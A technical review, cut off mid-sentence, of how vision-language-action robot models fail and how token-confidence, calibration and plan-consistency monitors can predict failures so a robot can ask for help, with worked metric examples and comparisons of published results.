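# Introspection in vision-language-action models: whether robots can anticipate their own failures and ask for help

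## What a vision-language-action model does and why it fails without warning

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that maps camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and a robot's state to motor commands. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from large amounts of internet data to connect pictures and text, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. VLA models are appealing because one model can fold laundry, clear a table or put a pot in a sink, depending on the instruction, whereas earlier learned controllers typically handled a single skill.

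Such a model outputs only movements. Its output has the same form before a missed grasp as before a good one, and nothing in it means "I am about to fail" or "I need help". *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) calls this gap a lack of introspection and proposes to fill it with confidence signals from the model's own output. Introspection here means a robot's ability to tell from its own processing that it is likely to fail, early enough for someone to act. The word implies nothing about consciousness.

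### One control cycle

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a real robot arm the task of putting a mushroom on a plate. Roboticists call the trained model that chooses the arm's actions a policy, and one complete attempt at the task, successful or not, a rollout.

At the start of each cycle, the policy receives new camera images, the instruction and the current joint angles. π0, a model from Physical Intelligence, takes two or three images per cycle (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *π0*). From this input the network computes an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions (a₁, a₂, …, a_H), with H = 50 in π0. The robot executes only the first part of the chunk, and then the cycle starts again with new images. With the company's later model, π0.7, the chunk length is still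 50, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of the actions (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). Most of the robots in that report take 50 commands a second, so the arm moves for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on each chunk.

Reaching for the mushroom, closing the fingers, lifting and carrying take many such cycles. The pictures at the start of each cycle show the mushroom either between the fingers or still on the table, so the input usually contains the information needed to notice a miss. However, the policy may not use it.

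The signals a monitor can read depend on how the network produces the chunk. A monitor is any component that watches a policy while it runs and outputs a failure score, which is higher when failure looks more likely. Some VLA models write actions the way a language model writes text, as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes the simplest version. Each action consists of seven numbers. For each number, the method takes the range of values in the training data, excluding the most extreme 1% at either end, and divides it into 256 equal bins. Each bin becomes a token, which replaces one of the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary. To choose a token, the network computes a probability for every entry. It may put 95% on one bin or spread its probability thinly over thirty, and a monitor can read that difference at every token.

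The model π0-FAST also outputs tokens, but they represent the chunk as a whole. The method, described in *FAST* (2025), first rescales the chunk and applies a discrete cosine transform to each action dimension, which rewrites the movement as a sum of slow and fast oscillations. It then rounds the coefficients, which sets the insignificant ones to zero, and compresses the rest into tokens. Reversing these steps recovers the movement, apart from rounding error. Karli and colleagues point out that the number of tokens varies from chunk to chunk and that tokens do not correspond one-to-one with actions, so low confidence in a token does not show which moment of the movement the model is unsure about.

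The other large family generates continuous numbers directly. π0 and its successor π0.5 do this by flow matching, a variant of diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In training, Black and colleagues take a demonstrated chunk A, draw random noise ε of the same shape and mix the two:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1.

The network takes the mixture and the observation as input and is trained so that its output v matches the direction from the noise to the demonstration, A − ε. The loss is the squared distance between the two. (The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, which is inconsistent with its own update rule.) At run time, the process starts from pure noise and produces a usable chunk in ten steps, A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1v.

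This procedure produces no token probabilities. The chunk is one sample, and different starting noise would have given another. A monitor can instead compare several samples or look at the network's internal activations. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift in the field from discrete tokens to continuous generation, which gives smoother motion, so the lack of token probabilities matters more over time. Some models combine both approaches. In π0.7, the main network learns to predict FAST tokens during training, while a smaller attached network, the action expert, generates the movement by flow matching. Token probabilities from such a model would belong to a prediction that the arm does not execute.

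### Why a missed grasp raises no alarm

In the mushroom experiment, the gripper missed the mushroom and hit the table when it had no help. Suppose the arm then rises with the gripper empty, moves to the plate, opens the gripper and withdraws. Every chunk in this sequence may be smooth and well within the range of normal movements. The placing motion is even a good one on its own, but it doesn't fit the scene because the gripper is holding nothing.

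Vision-language-action models fail without warning partly because of their training objective. Ai and colleagues write it as maximising the average of log π(actions | observations, context) over the training data, which means making the recorded actions as probable as possible given the camera images and the instruction. OpenVLA's loss counts errors on action tokens only, and π0's loss is the squared distance above. None of these formulas contains a term for whether the mushroom ended up on the plate, so a model can reach a very low loss without producing an estimate of success. The network may still hold information about success, though training does not require the model to express it. *SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector that reads such information from the internal activations.

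The training data make the problem worse because demonstrations come mostly from people who operate the robot well. In their recordings, an arm that rises with a closed gripper nearly always holds the object and then moves to the plate. A policy that imitates these recordings therefore has few examples from which to learn to treat an empty gripper differently. More generally, Black and colleagues note that training only on high-quality data does not teach a model to recover from mistakes, because such data rarely contain any. They propose training first on a broader and messier collection. That should help the arm try again, but it still gives the model no way to signal that it needs to.

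The model also always outputs an action, because it has no output that means "no good action is available". Decoding picks the most probable token no matter how flat the distribution is, and flow matching produces an action after its ten steps whatever the camera shows.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports running OpenVLA without any adaptation on a UR5e, a common industrial arm, including in a setup that copied the original training conditions as closely as possible. The arm moved stably, but it made largely the same motion whatever was in front of it. Someone watching only the commands would have seen no sign of a problem. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that several models performed almost the same when the instruction was reworded, and further experiments suggested that the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether. At least one newer model, π0.7, however, can follow instructions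 that contradict the habits in its training data, such as to put the dishes in the trash.

Ai and colleagues also gave that model an input label for mistakes. For training, they had people mark the segments of the data in which the robot made one. At run time, the label is always set to "false" to request error-free movement, so it stays "false" even after the robot misses a grasp. The label passes information from the operator to the model, whereas introspection would require the model to pass information about its own errors to the operator.

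*LM-X* (2026) describes a VLA model that also predicts task progress, events and its own uncertainty. In its tests on seven real tasks, LM-X succeeded in 73.5% of attempts on average, compared with 50.7% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. These success rates don't show how well the predicted uncertainty would warn of a failure.

### How often the policies fail

VLA models fail often enough for the lack of warning to matter. In 2025 *SAFE* put success at 80–90% on tasks that models had seen in training and at 30–60% on new ones. The figures for π0.7 are higher, often above 90% on seen tasks and 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. The difference may not reflect a trend, because the tasks and robots differ and π0.7's developers ran their own evaluation. Ai and colleagues also concede that their training set is so large that it is hard to say which tasks are truly unseen. Even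 if the π0.7 figures are taken at face value, 20–40% of attempts at something new fail.

Other results from 2026 are less favourable. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5 averaged 59% on seen simulated tasks and 24% on unseen ones. *Zero-WAM* (2026) tested three world-action models on seven simulated tasks held out of training. These models are closely related to VLA models but also predict how the scene will develop. The best reached 47%, and the other two stayed below 18%. Training on the task does not guarantee good results either. All the models in the LM-X comparison were trained for each of the seven tasks, and π0.5 still averaged only 36.4%.

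Much of the remaining evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Its four standard suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) have ten tasks each. The Long suite, also called LIBERO-10, contains multi-step tasks and is widely considered the hardest.

Models have little left to gain on the unmodified benchmark. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 1,967 successes in 2,000 episodes, or 98.35%, and cites 96.85% for π0.5. Results change when researchers keep the same tasks but introduce a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. *LIBERO-Plus* varies the camera position, the lighting, the robot's starting pose and four other factors, and *RoboSeed* (2026) applies the same variations to a newer model, ABot-M0. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) disturbs the images, the instruction, the robot's sense of its own position, the actions and the environment. *LIBERO-RIG*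 (2026) changes the hardware setup at five levels of severity.

| Source | Model | Standard conditions | Altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-Plus* | several models, most harmful variations | 95% | below 30% |
| *RoboSeed* | ABot-M0, average over all variations | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| *LIBERO-MOR* | GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% |
| *LIBERO-MOR* | CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| *LIBERO-RIG* | eight models pooled, highest severity | 93.2% | 50.9% |

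The first two rows are not directly comparable, because one gives the worst cases and the other an average, but the general pattern is clear. In *LIBERO-RIG*, the mildest change barely lowers success (91.4%), but success then falls to 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and finally 50.9%. Moving the scene camera to a new mount cuts it nearly in half. Somebody who remounts a camera in a workshop may not think of this as changing the robot's task, and the success rate on the data sheet will not reflect that about half of attempts are now likely to fail. The robot therefore has to estimate its own chance of success during the attempt.

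### What introspection would have to provide

In the mushroom example, a useful warning would come while the robot's fingers are closing beside the mushroom, or at the latest before the arm moves toward the plate. To give such warnings reliably, a robot would need all of the following.

- A signal that differs between rollouts heading for failure and rollouts heading for success. The failure score need not be a probability, but it has to be higher, as a rule, when the grasp is about to miss.
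- Enough time to act. Podolinsky and colleagues measure this against the failure onset, the moment at which the policy makes an obvious mistake or progress stalls so badly that someone would have to intervene. An alarm that sounds when the empty gripper opens above the plate is correct but no longer prevents anything. The computation also has to fit into the control cycle, which for π0.7 lasts half a second or less.
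- Known error rates. An operator has to know how many good attempts the alarm will interrupt and how many failures will slip past it. Without those two numbers nobody can decide how far to rely on it.
- Validity on tasks that the monitor has never seen. *SAFE* argues that collecting rollouts and training a new detector for every new task is impractical for a general-purpose policy. Nor can the monitor simply treat whatever is unfamiliar as a failure, since π0.7 completes most of its attempts at unseen tasks and such a monitor would stop nearly all of them.
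- A connection to some response, such as stopping, backing up or asking a person. For planners that choose among a handful of high-level steps, a method called KnowNo already links uncertainty to a request for help, but a VLA model issues long streams of low-level commands and offers no such short list of options.

Podolinsky and colleagues add that a monitor should indicate the kind of failure, because a bad grasp and a bad placement need different corrections.

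The earlier a monitor has to warn of a failure, the harder it is for the warning to be accurate. Once the gripper has closed on air, the mistake is obvious but has already happened. Half a second earlier, the gripper may be two centimetres off course, an error the policy often corrects by itself. Karli and colleagues note that errors in VLA models tend to build up gradually through drift and misalignment, so many rollouts have no sharp onset for a monitor to detect.

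### Measuring a monitor on ten rollouts

Suppose a monitor runs during ten attempts at the mushroom task, six successful and four failed. It updates its failure score every control cycle and raises an alarm as soon as the score reaches 0.60 (all numbers here are invented).

| Rollout | Outcome | Highest score | Alarm in cycle | Failure onset in cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.10 | none | |
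| 2 | success | 0.20 | none | |
| 3 | success | 0.30 | none | |
| 4 | success | 0.40 | none | |
| 5 | success | 0.50 | none | |
| 6 | success | 0.70 | 9 | |
| 7 | failure | 0.95 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | failure | 0.85 | 15 | 15 |
| 9 | failure | 0.65 | 20 | 14 |
| 10 | failure | 0.45 | none | 11 |

The false alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm. Here it raises one in rollout 6, one of six successes, so the rate is 17%. The early detection rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the alarm comes at or before the failure onset. This happens in rollouts 7 and 8. In rollout 9 the alarm comes six cycles after the onset, and in rollout 10 it never comes, so the rate is two out of four, or 50%. If the timing were ignored, rollout 9 would also count and the rate would be 75%.

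Both rates depend on the threshold. At 0.42, the monitor would also catch rollout 10, and its other alarms would come no later than they do now. But it would also interrupt rollout 5, which would double the false alarm rate to 33%. At 0.75, it would raise no false alarms, but it would also raise no alarm in rollout 9 or 10.

Researchers often compare monitors using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. Failed rollouts 7 and 8 score higher than all six successes, rollout 9 scores higher than five, and rollout 10 scores higher than four. The failure therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs,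 which gives an AUROC of 87.5%.

Computed this way, the AUROC ignores timing. If the scores in rollouts 7 and 8 had risen only after the gripper had opened over the plate, the highest scores would be the same and the AUROC would still be 87.5%, but the early detection rate would drop to zero. Podolinsky and colleagues criticise earlier work for this. They instead plot the early detection rate against the false alarm rate and take the area under that curve. They stop at a false alarm rate of 40% because they consider a monitor that interrupts a larger share of good attempts impractical to deploy.

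The example also shows why the number of failures behind a percentage matters. With four failed rollouts, one alarm that comes a cycle later can change the early detection rate by 25 percentage points. On standard LIBERO, where the best policies fail in about 2% of attempts, collecting four failures takes about 200 rollouts.

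## Reading confidence from the action tokens

A monitor can read a VLA model's token probabilities without extra sensors or changes to the policy. It is less clear whether these probabilities predict failure, because they measure the model's confidence in the next movement rather than the task's chance of success.

### Four measures of uncertainty

At each position in the output, the network gives every entry in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

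p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The policy picks the most probable token, adds it to the input and computes the distribution for the next position. OpenVLA does this seven times per action, and π0-FAST does it a varying number of times per action chunk.

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the negative log-probability of the chosen token, −log p. Entropy, H = −Σ p(k) log p(k), uses the whole distribution. Here are both for a four-token vocabulary, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

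| Token | Probabilities | Negative log-probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| confident | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| hesitant | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.28 |

The uncertain token has an entropy of 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four candidates, so the choice is nearly a random guess. But entropy is a weak indicator of danger. If the four candidates are neighbouring bins in OpenVLA, the arm will do nearly the same thing whichever one the policy picks. If two of them mean "far left" and two "far right", the entropy is the same, but the choice may determine whether the attempt succeeds.

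Karli and colleagues add two measures from LogTokU, a method for language models. Softmax discards some information, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. LogTokU keeps the raw level and treats the K largest logits, α₁ to α_K, as amounts of evidence. With α₀ as their sum and ψ as the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function), the measures are:

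AU = −Σ (α_k / α₀) [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

EU = K / Σ (α_k + 1)

AU stands for aleatoric uncertainty, or ambiguity in the situation itself. EU stands for epistemic uncertainty, a gap in what the model has learned. With K = 2, if the two leading tokens both have a logit of 20, each has a probability of 50%, AU is 0.68 and EU is 0.05. If both logits are 2, the probabilities are still 50% each and AU is similar, at 0.58, but EU rises to 0.33. The first pattern would fit a mushroom that demonstrators approached equally often from the left and the right, while the second would fit an object unlike anything in the training data.

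This interpretation is questionable because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly fix the overall level of the logits. Karli and colleagues also test the four measures only together, so their results do not show what AU and EU contribute.

### A small network that reads the sequence

INSIGHT, the monitor that Karli and colleagues built, computes the four measures for every token in a control cycle, which they call a step. It arranges them in a grid with one row per measure and one column per token. A transformer with about 300,000 parameters, much smaller than the policy, takes the grid as input and outputs a help score between 0 and 1. It receives the order of the tokens within one chunk but no information from earlier steps.

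The policy was π0-FAST on an xArm7, an arm absent from the model's original training data. Karli and colleagues fine-tuned it on 80,419 recorded action steps in a toy kitchen, then had it attempt four tasks: lifting a carrot, lifting an eggplant, putting corn in a pot and putting the pot in a sink. They collected 160 rollouts under familiar conditions, with four starting configurations per task, and another 469 in which they moved or turned the objects or introduced new ones. They also collected 500 rollouts in the simulated LIBERO-10 suite, using a separately fine-tuned copy of π0-FAST.

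The monitor was trained in two ways, with step labels and with episode labels. For step labels, an expert looked at the camera image and the proposed action, and marked the step as needing help if the action did not advance the task. These labels are slow to produce and partly subjective. Episode labels record only whether the rollout succeeded. They are objective and easy to collect, but they don't show where a failed rollout went wrong.

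Training on episode labels takes an extra operation, because the network scores steps while the label belongs to the whole rollout. Karli and colleagues assume that a successful rollout needed no help at any step and that a failed one needed it at least once. They combine the raw step scores ℓ_t by log-sum-exp pooling:

L = (1/λ) log Σ_t exp(λ ℓ_t), with λ = 6

Suppose a rollout has three steps with raw scores −3, −3 and 1. Their average, −1.7, would correspond to a failure probability of 16%, but the pooled score is almost exactly 1, which corresponds to 73%. One high-scoring step is therefore enough to mark the rollout as a failure, and in training, nearly all of the correction goes to that step. Pooling also gives longer rollouts slightly higher scores. If all N steps have the same score, it adds (log N)/6, which is 0.45 for 15 steps.

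For comparison, Karli and colleagues set a threshold on one number per step, either the entropy or the perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability). They used conformal prediction to choose a threshold that would miss at most 20% of the cases that need help. The results below are for familiar conditions, with step labels as the ground truth. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, recall is the share of help-needing steps that triggered an alarm, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

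| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on step labels | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Transformer trained on episode labels | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Threshold on entropy | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Threshold on perplexity | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

An F1 of 0.45 shows hardly any signal. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 27% of the steps needed help, so a monitor that asked for help at every step would reach an F1 of about 0.43.

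The figure of 0.29 for episode labels, by contrast, understates that monitor's performance. It is trained to find one bad step per failed rollout, but the test penalises it for missing the others. An operator usually needs only one alarm. When Karli and colleagues tested on rollout outcomes instead, both transformers had an F1 of 0.75. The one trained on step labels caught 96% of the failures, but its precision of 0.64 implies that it also interrupted roughly four in ten successful rollouts. The one trained on episode labels caught 73% of the failures and interrupted about one in nine successful rollouts.

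The timing test points the same way.

| Monitor | First alarm in failed rollouts | Alarms per successful rollout | Alarms per failed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, step labels | step 5.6 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| Transformer, episode labels | step 7.9 | 0.12 | 1.6 |
| Entropy threshold, set from episode labels | step 6.9 | 0.46 | 1.7 |

The alarm counts and rates imply rollouts of about 15 steps, so step labels move the first alarm from around the middle of the attempt to a little over a third of the way through. It is unclear whether that is early enough, because the table does not show when failures began relative to the alarms. However, Karli and colleagues report that the monitor with step labels raises an alarm when the gripper starts to drift away from the object, while the monitor with episode labels sometimes does so only after progress has stalled.

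With moved or unfamiliar objects, the F1 of the better transformer fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on step labels, and it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. The entropy threshold scored 0.56, but flagging every step would have beaten both with 0.60, because about 43% of the steps now needed help. Accuracy is more informative here, and the transformer's was 69%, compared with 50% for the threshold. On rollout outcomes the transformer still reached an F1 of 0.82, but calling every rollout a failure would have scored 0.77, because 63% of the shifted rollouts failed.

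The simulated rollouts were a harder test, because both the tasks and the policy's training had changed. The step-label monitor caught 39% of the failures when trained on the 160 familiar rollouts, and 72% when trained on all 629 real ones, with an F1 of 0.75. Karli and colleagues describe this as close to the 0.92 reached by a monitor trained in the simulator itself. It is surprising that the monitor transferred this well, but a gap of 0.17 is still large.

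### Whether stated confidence matches success

A help score ranks situations, but someone deciding whether to let the robot handle a wine glass would rather know the probability that it will succeed. That probability should be calibrated, meaning that among attempts with 80% confidence, 80% should succeed. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether token probabilities are calibrated. They averaged the probabilities of the action's chosen tokens and treated the result as the robot's confidence that the task would succeed. In most of their experiments, they measured this confidence before the arm had moved.

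They tested OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA on four LIBERO suites, plus two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three of them. That makes 22 combinations of model and suite, each with 500 simulated trials. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), they sorted the 500 trials by confidence and split them into 12 equal groups. In each group they compared the average confidence with the share of successes, and the ECE is the average size of the gap:

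ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |success rate in B_m − mean confidence in B_m|

If one of two equal-sized groups has 90% confidence and an 80% success rate, and the other has 70% confidence and a 75% success rate, the gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points and the ECE is their average, 0.075.

A low ECE is not enough for a good monitor, because a forecast that always equals the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives every attempt the same confidence. Zollo and Zemel therefore also report the Brier score, the mean of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination between successes and failures. For a success rate of p, the constant forecast has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which the last column gives for comparison.

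| Model and suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

The constant forecast has the lower Brier score in all 22 combinations, not only these five. It is based on the actual success rate, which a robot facing a new task would not have. Still, the comparison shows how little the raw confidence helps predict, before an individual attempt starts, whether it will succeed. Zollo and Zemel ran a related check, replacing every trial's confidence with the average for its model and suite, and the Brier scores generally changed little.

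OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated where they succeeded more often, while UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. Zollo and Zemel suggest that this difference comes from what the tokens represent. In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, a token stands for a value of one movement dimension, whereas UniVLA's tokens are learned codes and NORA's represent a compressed chunk of actions. Calibration also depends on how the tokens' confidences are combined. Using the most confident of OpenVLA's seven tokens instead of the average gives an ECE of 0.251, which equals the model's average failure rate across the four suites. One would expect this if at least one token's confidence were nearly always close to 100%.

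Confidence becomes more useful once the robot is moving. In six combinations with OpenVLA, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the rollout, when the gap in confidence between successful and failed attempts also tended to be widest. After that, calibration levelled off or got worse. Zollo and Zemel explain the late decline by noting that after an irreversible failure, the policy may still assign a high probability to its next action even though the chance of success is close to zero. In the mushroom example, a monitor that relies on the tokens could therefore report rising confidence while the arm carries an empty gripper to the plate.

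The halfway point of a task can't be identified until the rollout ends, because it depends on the rollout's total length. Zollo and Zemel measured progress after the rollouts ended, and suggest that a robot could estimate it during a task from the camera or the elapsed time. They also sketch a rule that would stop the arm only if it is near an object and its confidence is in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence dropped before the arm touched the bottle, which it later knocked over. In another, confidence fell below the limit during a successful grasp. They present these attempts as illustrations and report no error rate for the rule.

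Two simple corrections reduced the calibration error. The first, a prompt ensemble, runs the model on 20 rewordings of the instruction and averages the confidences, while the arm follows the original wording. On the Spatial suite, the ECE fell from 0.088 to 0.053 for OpenVLA, barely changed for UniVLA (0.162 to 0.157), and rose slightly for MolmoAct. The rewordings changed at least one of the six motion tokens in more than half of the cases, but the decision to open or close the gripper agreed over 99% of the time. Some of the variation in confidence therefore comes from phrasing rather than the task. The Brier scores improved much less than the ECE.

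The other correction builds on Platt scaling, a standard method that learns two numbers, a and b, from past outcomes and replaces the confidence c with σ(ac + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Zollo and Zemel fit a separate pair for each dimension of the movement and average the results, because calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. They fitted the pairs on 20% of the trials and tested on the rest, which cut the ECE by almost 20% in some cases compared with a single pair for all dimensions. Ordinary Platt scaling with a positive a preserves the ranking of attempts by risk, and therefore the AUROC, but separate scaling can change both because it alters how much each dimension counts.

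All of these tests ran in simulation with models fine-tuned for the tasks, so they show little about calibration on a real arm or an unfamiliar task.

### Learning from the next step

While Platt scaling adjusts a single number, *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the chance of success at every step of a rollout from the token probabilities so far. The paper evaluates these estimates with a sequential Brier score, the mean of (f(h_t) − y)², where h_t is everything recorded up to step t, f(h_t) is the estimate at that step, and y is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails.

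The usual way to train such a network gives every step the final outcome as its target. Suppose the robot picks up a cup perfectly and drops it just before the end. All the good early steps then count as examples of failure. Temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, uses the network's own estimate at the next step as the target, and only the last step uses the outcome:

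loss = Σ_{t<T} (f(h_t) − f(h_{t+1}))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

If the estimate is 0.9 while the robot lifts the cup and 0.8 one step later, training pulls the first value towards 0.8 rather than zero. Over many passes, information about the outcome spreads back to earlier steps of the rollout, and the network averages over all attempts that went through similar situations. The targets come from a copy of the network that is updated only occasionally, which keeps training stable. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues borrow this method from reinforcement learning because, as they prove, the best predictor under the sequential Brier score equals the policy's value function, which is the expected future reward.

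Raw token scores can mislead. If demonstrators open and close an empty gripper at random while the arm moves, a policy that imitates them will be highly uncertain about the gripper at those moments, even though its position doesn't affect the task. A monitor can learn to ignore that uncertainty only from data showing which rollouts succeeded.

For the simulated tests, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained the monitor on seven LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other three, averaging over 21 random splits. They also used published recordings of two real arms, a WidowX and a Franka. The table gives the AUROC on tasks that were not in the monitor's training data.

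| Policy and setting | Average token log-probability | Sequence reader, usual training | Sequence reader, temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 48.1% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 40.3% | 54.4% | 70.2% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 48.1% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX | 48.3% | 67.1% | 73.0% |
| π0-FAST, real Franka | 48.0% | 53.3% | 57.4% |

Most of the gain usually comes from reading the sequence with a trained network. Temporal-difference training adds under one point in two of the five settings, four to six points on the real arms and 16 for UniVLA. When the monitor was a simpler network reading the policy's internal activations one step at a time, temporal-difference training lowered the AUROC on unseen tasks in all six settings compared with ordinary training. It improves the sequential Brier score more consistently. For OpenVLA on unseen LIBERO-10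 tasks, the token reader scored 0.197, compared with about 0.25 for a constant forecast at the policy's 52% success rate.

The token readers' 57.4% on the Franka is too close to chance to be of much use to an operator. Monitors that read internal activations did clearly better than the token readers on both real arms, reaching 83% on the WidowX and 68% on the Franka.

### Finding the critical seconds

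*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a simple formula but changes how it combines the entropies. A successful rollout may contain many harmless uncertain moments, while a failed one may show high uncertainty only briefly, around the mistake. Averaging over hundreds of steps hides that brief rise, a problem the paper calls the averaging trap. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, mean entropy separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 46.8%, slightly worse than chance.

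The method slides a window along the rollout, averages the entropy inside it and keeps the highest average. It also changes the weight of an entropy value when the commanded movement reverses direction from one step to the next, on the theory that shaking is a sign of trouble. An automatic search over past rollouts picks the window length, the weight for reversals and a weight for each dimension of movement.

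| Score for OpenVLA | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 84.5% | 54.2% | 64.1% | 46.8% |
| Highest window | 90.8% | 76.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| Highest window, weighted for reversals | 91.9% | 77.2% | 84.1% | 73.8% |
| All weights chosen by search | 93.6% | 79.3% | 81.1% | 83.8% |

The window contributes most of the improvement on the Object and Goal suites and a large part of it on LIBERO-10. The best windows cover about 50 to 90 steps, or 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, so the useful signal lasts about as long as a grasp. Using only the most uncertain moment did worse than the plain average.

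The case for reversals is weaker than Tang and colleagues suggest. For the Spatial suite and LIBERO-10, the search gave reversals a weight of 0.95 and steady movement 0.05. For Object and Goal it did the opposite, giving reversals only 0.05, so a shaking arm hardly counted. The gripper received the maximum weight in all four suites, which fits how many attempts fail at the grasp. The settings found on the Spatial suite also worked reasonably well on the other suites without further adjustment, giving 78.0% on Object, 81.9% on Goal and 71.5% on LIBERO-10.

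These figures probably overstate how well the method would work as a live alarm. In LIBERO, the simulator stops a rollout when the task succeeds, while a failed attempt runs until the time limit, which is 520 steps for LIBERO-10. A longer rollout contains more windows, so its highest window score tends to be higher whatever the robot is doing. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues avoid this by cutting every rollout of a task to the length of the shortest before computing the AUROC. Tang and colleagues describe no such control. They also score completed rollouts, so 83.8% does not indicate how early the warning would come.

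### Why simple token scores fail and sequences work

In *SAFE*'s comparison, simple token scores had an AUROC of 44% to 54% for OpenVLA, which is close to chance, though they reached 69% in one case for π0-FAST. Karli and colleagues conclude that token uncertainty does predict when a robot needs help, but they used a different kind of monitor. *SAFE* tested averages and maxima, while their monitor, INSIGHT, reads the individual tokens in order. When Karli and colleagues tested a single score, it did barely better than constant alarms, which agrees with *SAFE*.

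The best evidence for this explanation comes from Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, because they compared both kinds of monitor on the same rollouts, with the same labels and on unseen tasks. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the average token score stayed at 48% and the trained reader reached 73%, so averaging had removed information that was in the tokens. However, "sequence" means the order of tokens inside one chunk in INSIGHT, whereas Francis-Meretzki and colleagues follow the probabilities from step to step. A trained reader also learns from labels of success and failure, which a plain average doesn't use. None of these experiments shows how much of the improvement comes from the order and how much from the training.

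Differences between the tests probably also explain some of the contrast. INSIGHT's best result is for recognising when the current action makes no progress, while *SAFE* tests whether a monitor can predict the outcome of the whole attempt. INSIGHT's test set was also easier. Its 160 familiar rollouts share 16 starting configurations, about ten each, so the monitor had probably trained on near-copies of the test situations, whereas *SAFE* held out entire tasks. Much of INSIGHT's advantage disappeared when Karli and colleagues changed the objects and their positions. The choice of policy matters too, since both simple scores and trained readers did better in simulation with π0-FAST than with OpenVLA.

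It is still unclear how well a trained reader transfers to a new robot. INSIGHT kept part of its accuracy when it moved from the xArm7 to the simulator. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues went in the other direction, from OpenVLA in LIBERO-10 to OpenVLA on the real WidowX, and the AUROC fell to 53.7%. Rollout length could explain part of the difference. In the simulator, failed attempts run longer and so include more steps at which the reader can raise an alarm, and Karli and colleagues mention no correction for this. The WidowX rollouts all lasted 50 steps, so length could not help distinguish failures from successes.

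## Comparing the model's planned actions with one another

Flow-matching models such as π0.5 don't produce token probabilities, but a monitor can still compare the actions they plan. A policy that keeps changing its plan, or that produces very different plans for the same scene, may be about to fail. A monitor can detect changes of plan by comparing the action chunks from successive control cycles. Detecting disagreement about a single scene requires generating several chunks for the same cycle, which takes more computation.

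### How two plans overlap

A robot that executes only part of each chunk has two plans for the same stretch of time. With π0.7, for example, each new chunk overlaps the old one by 25 or 35 time steps. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used this overlap to build a monitor called STAC. They reason that the old chunk contains an implicit prediction of how the scene will develop, so the new chunk will not match it if the scene develops differently.

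The simplest version to calculate is action chunk consistency (ACC), which Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) propose in *VLA-FAIL*. For chunks of H actions, of which the robot executes R, the score is:

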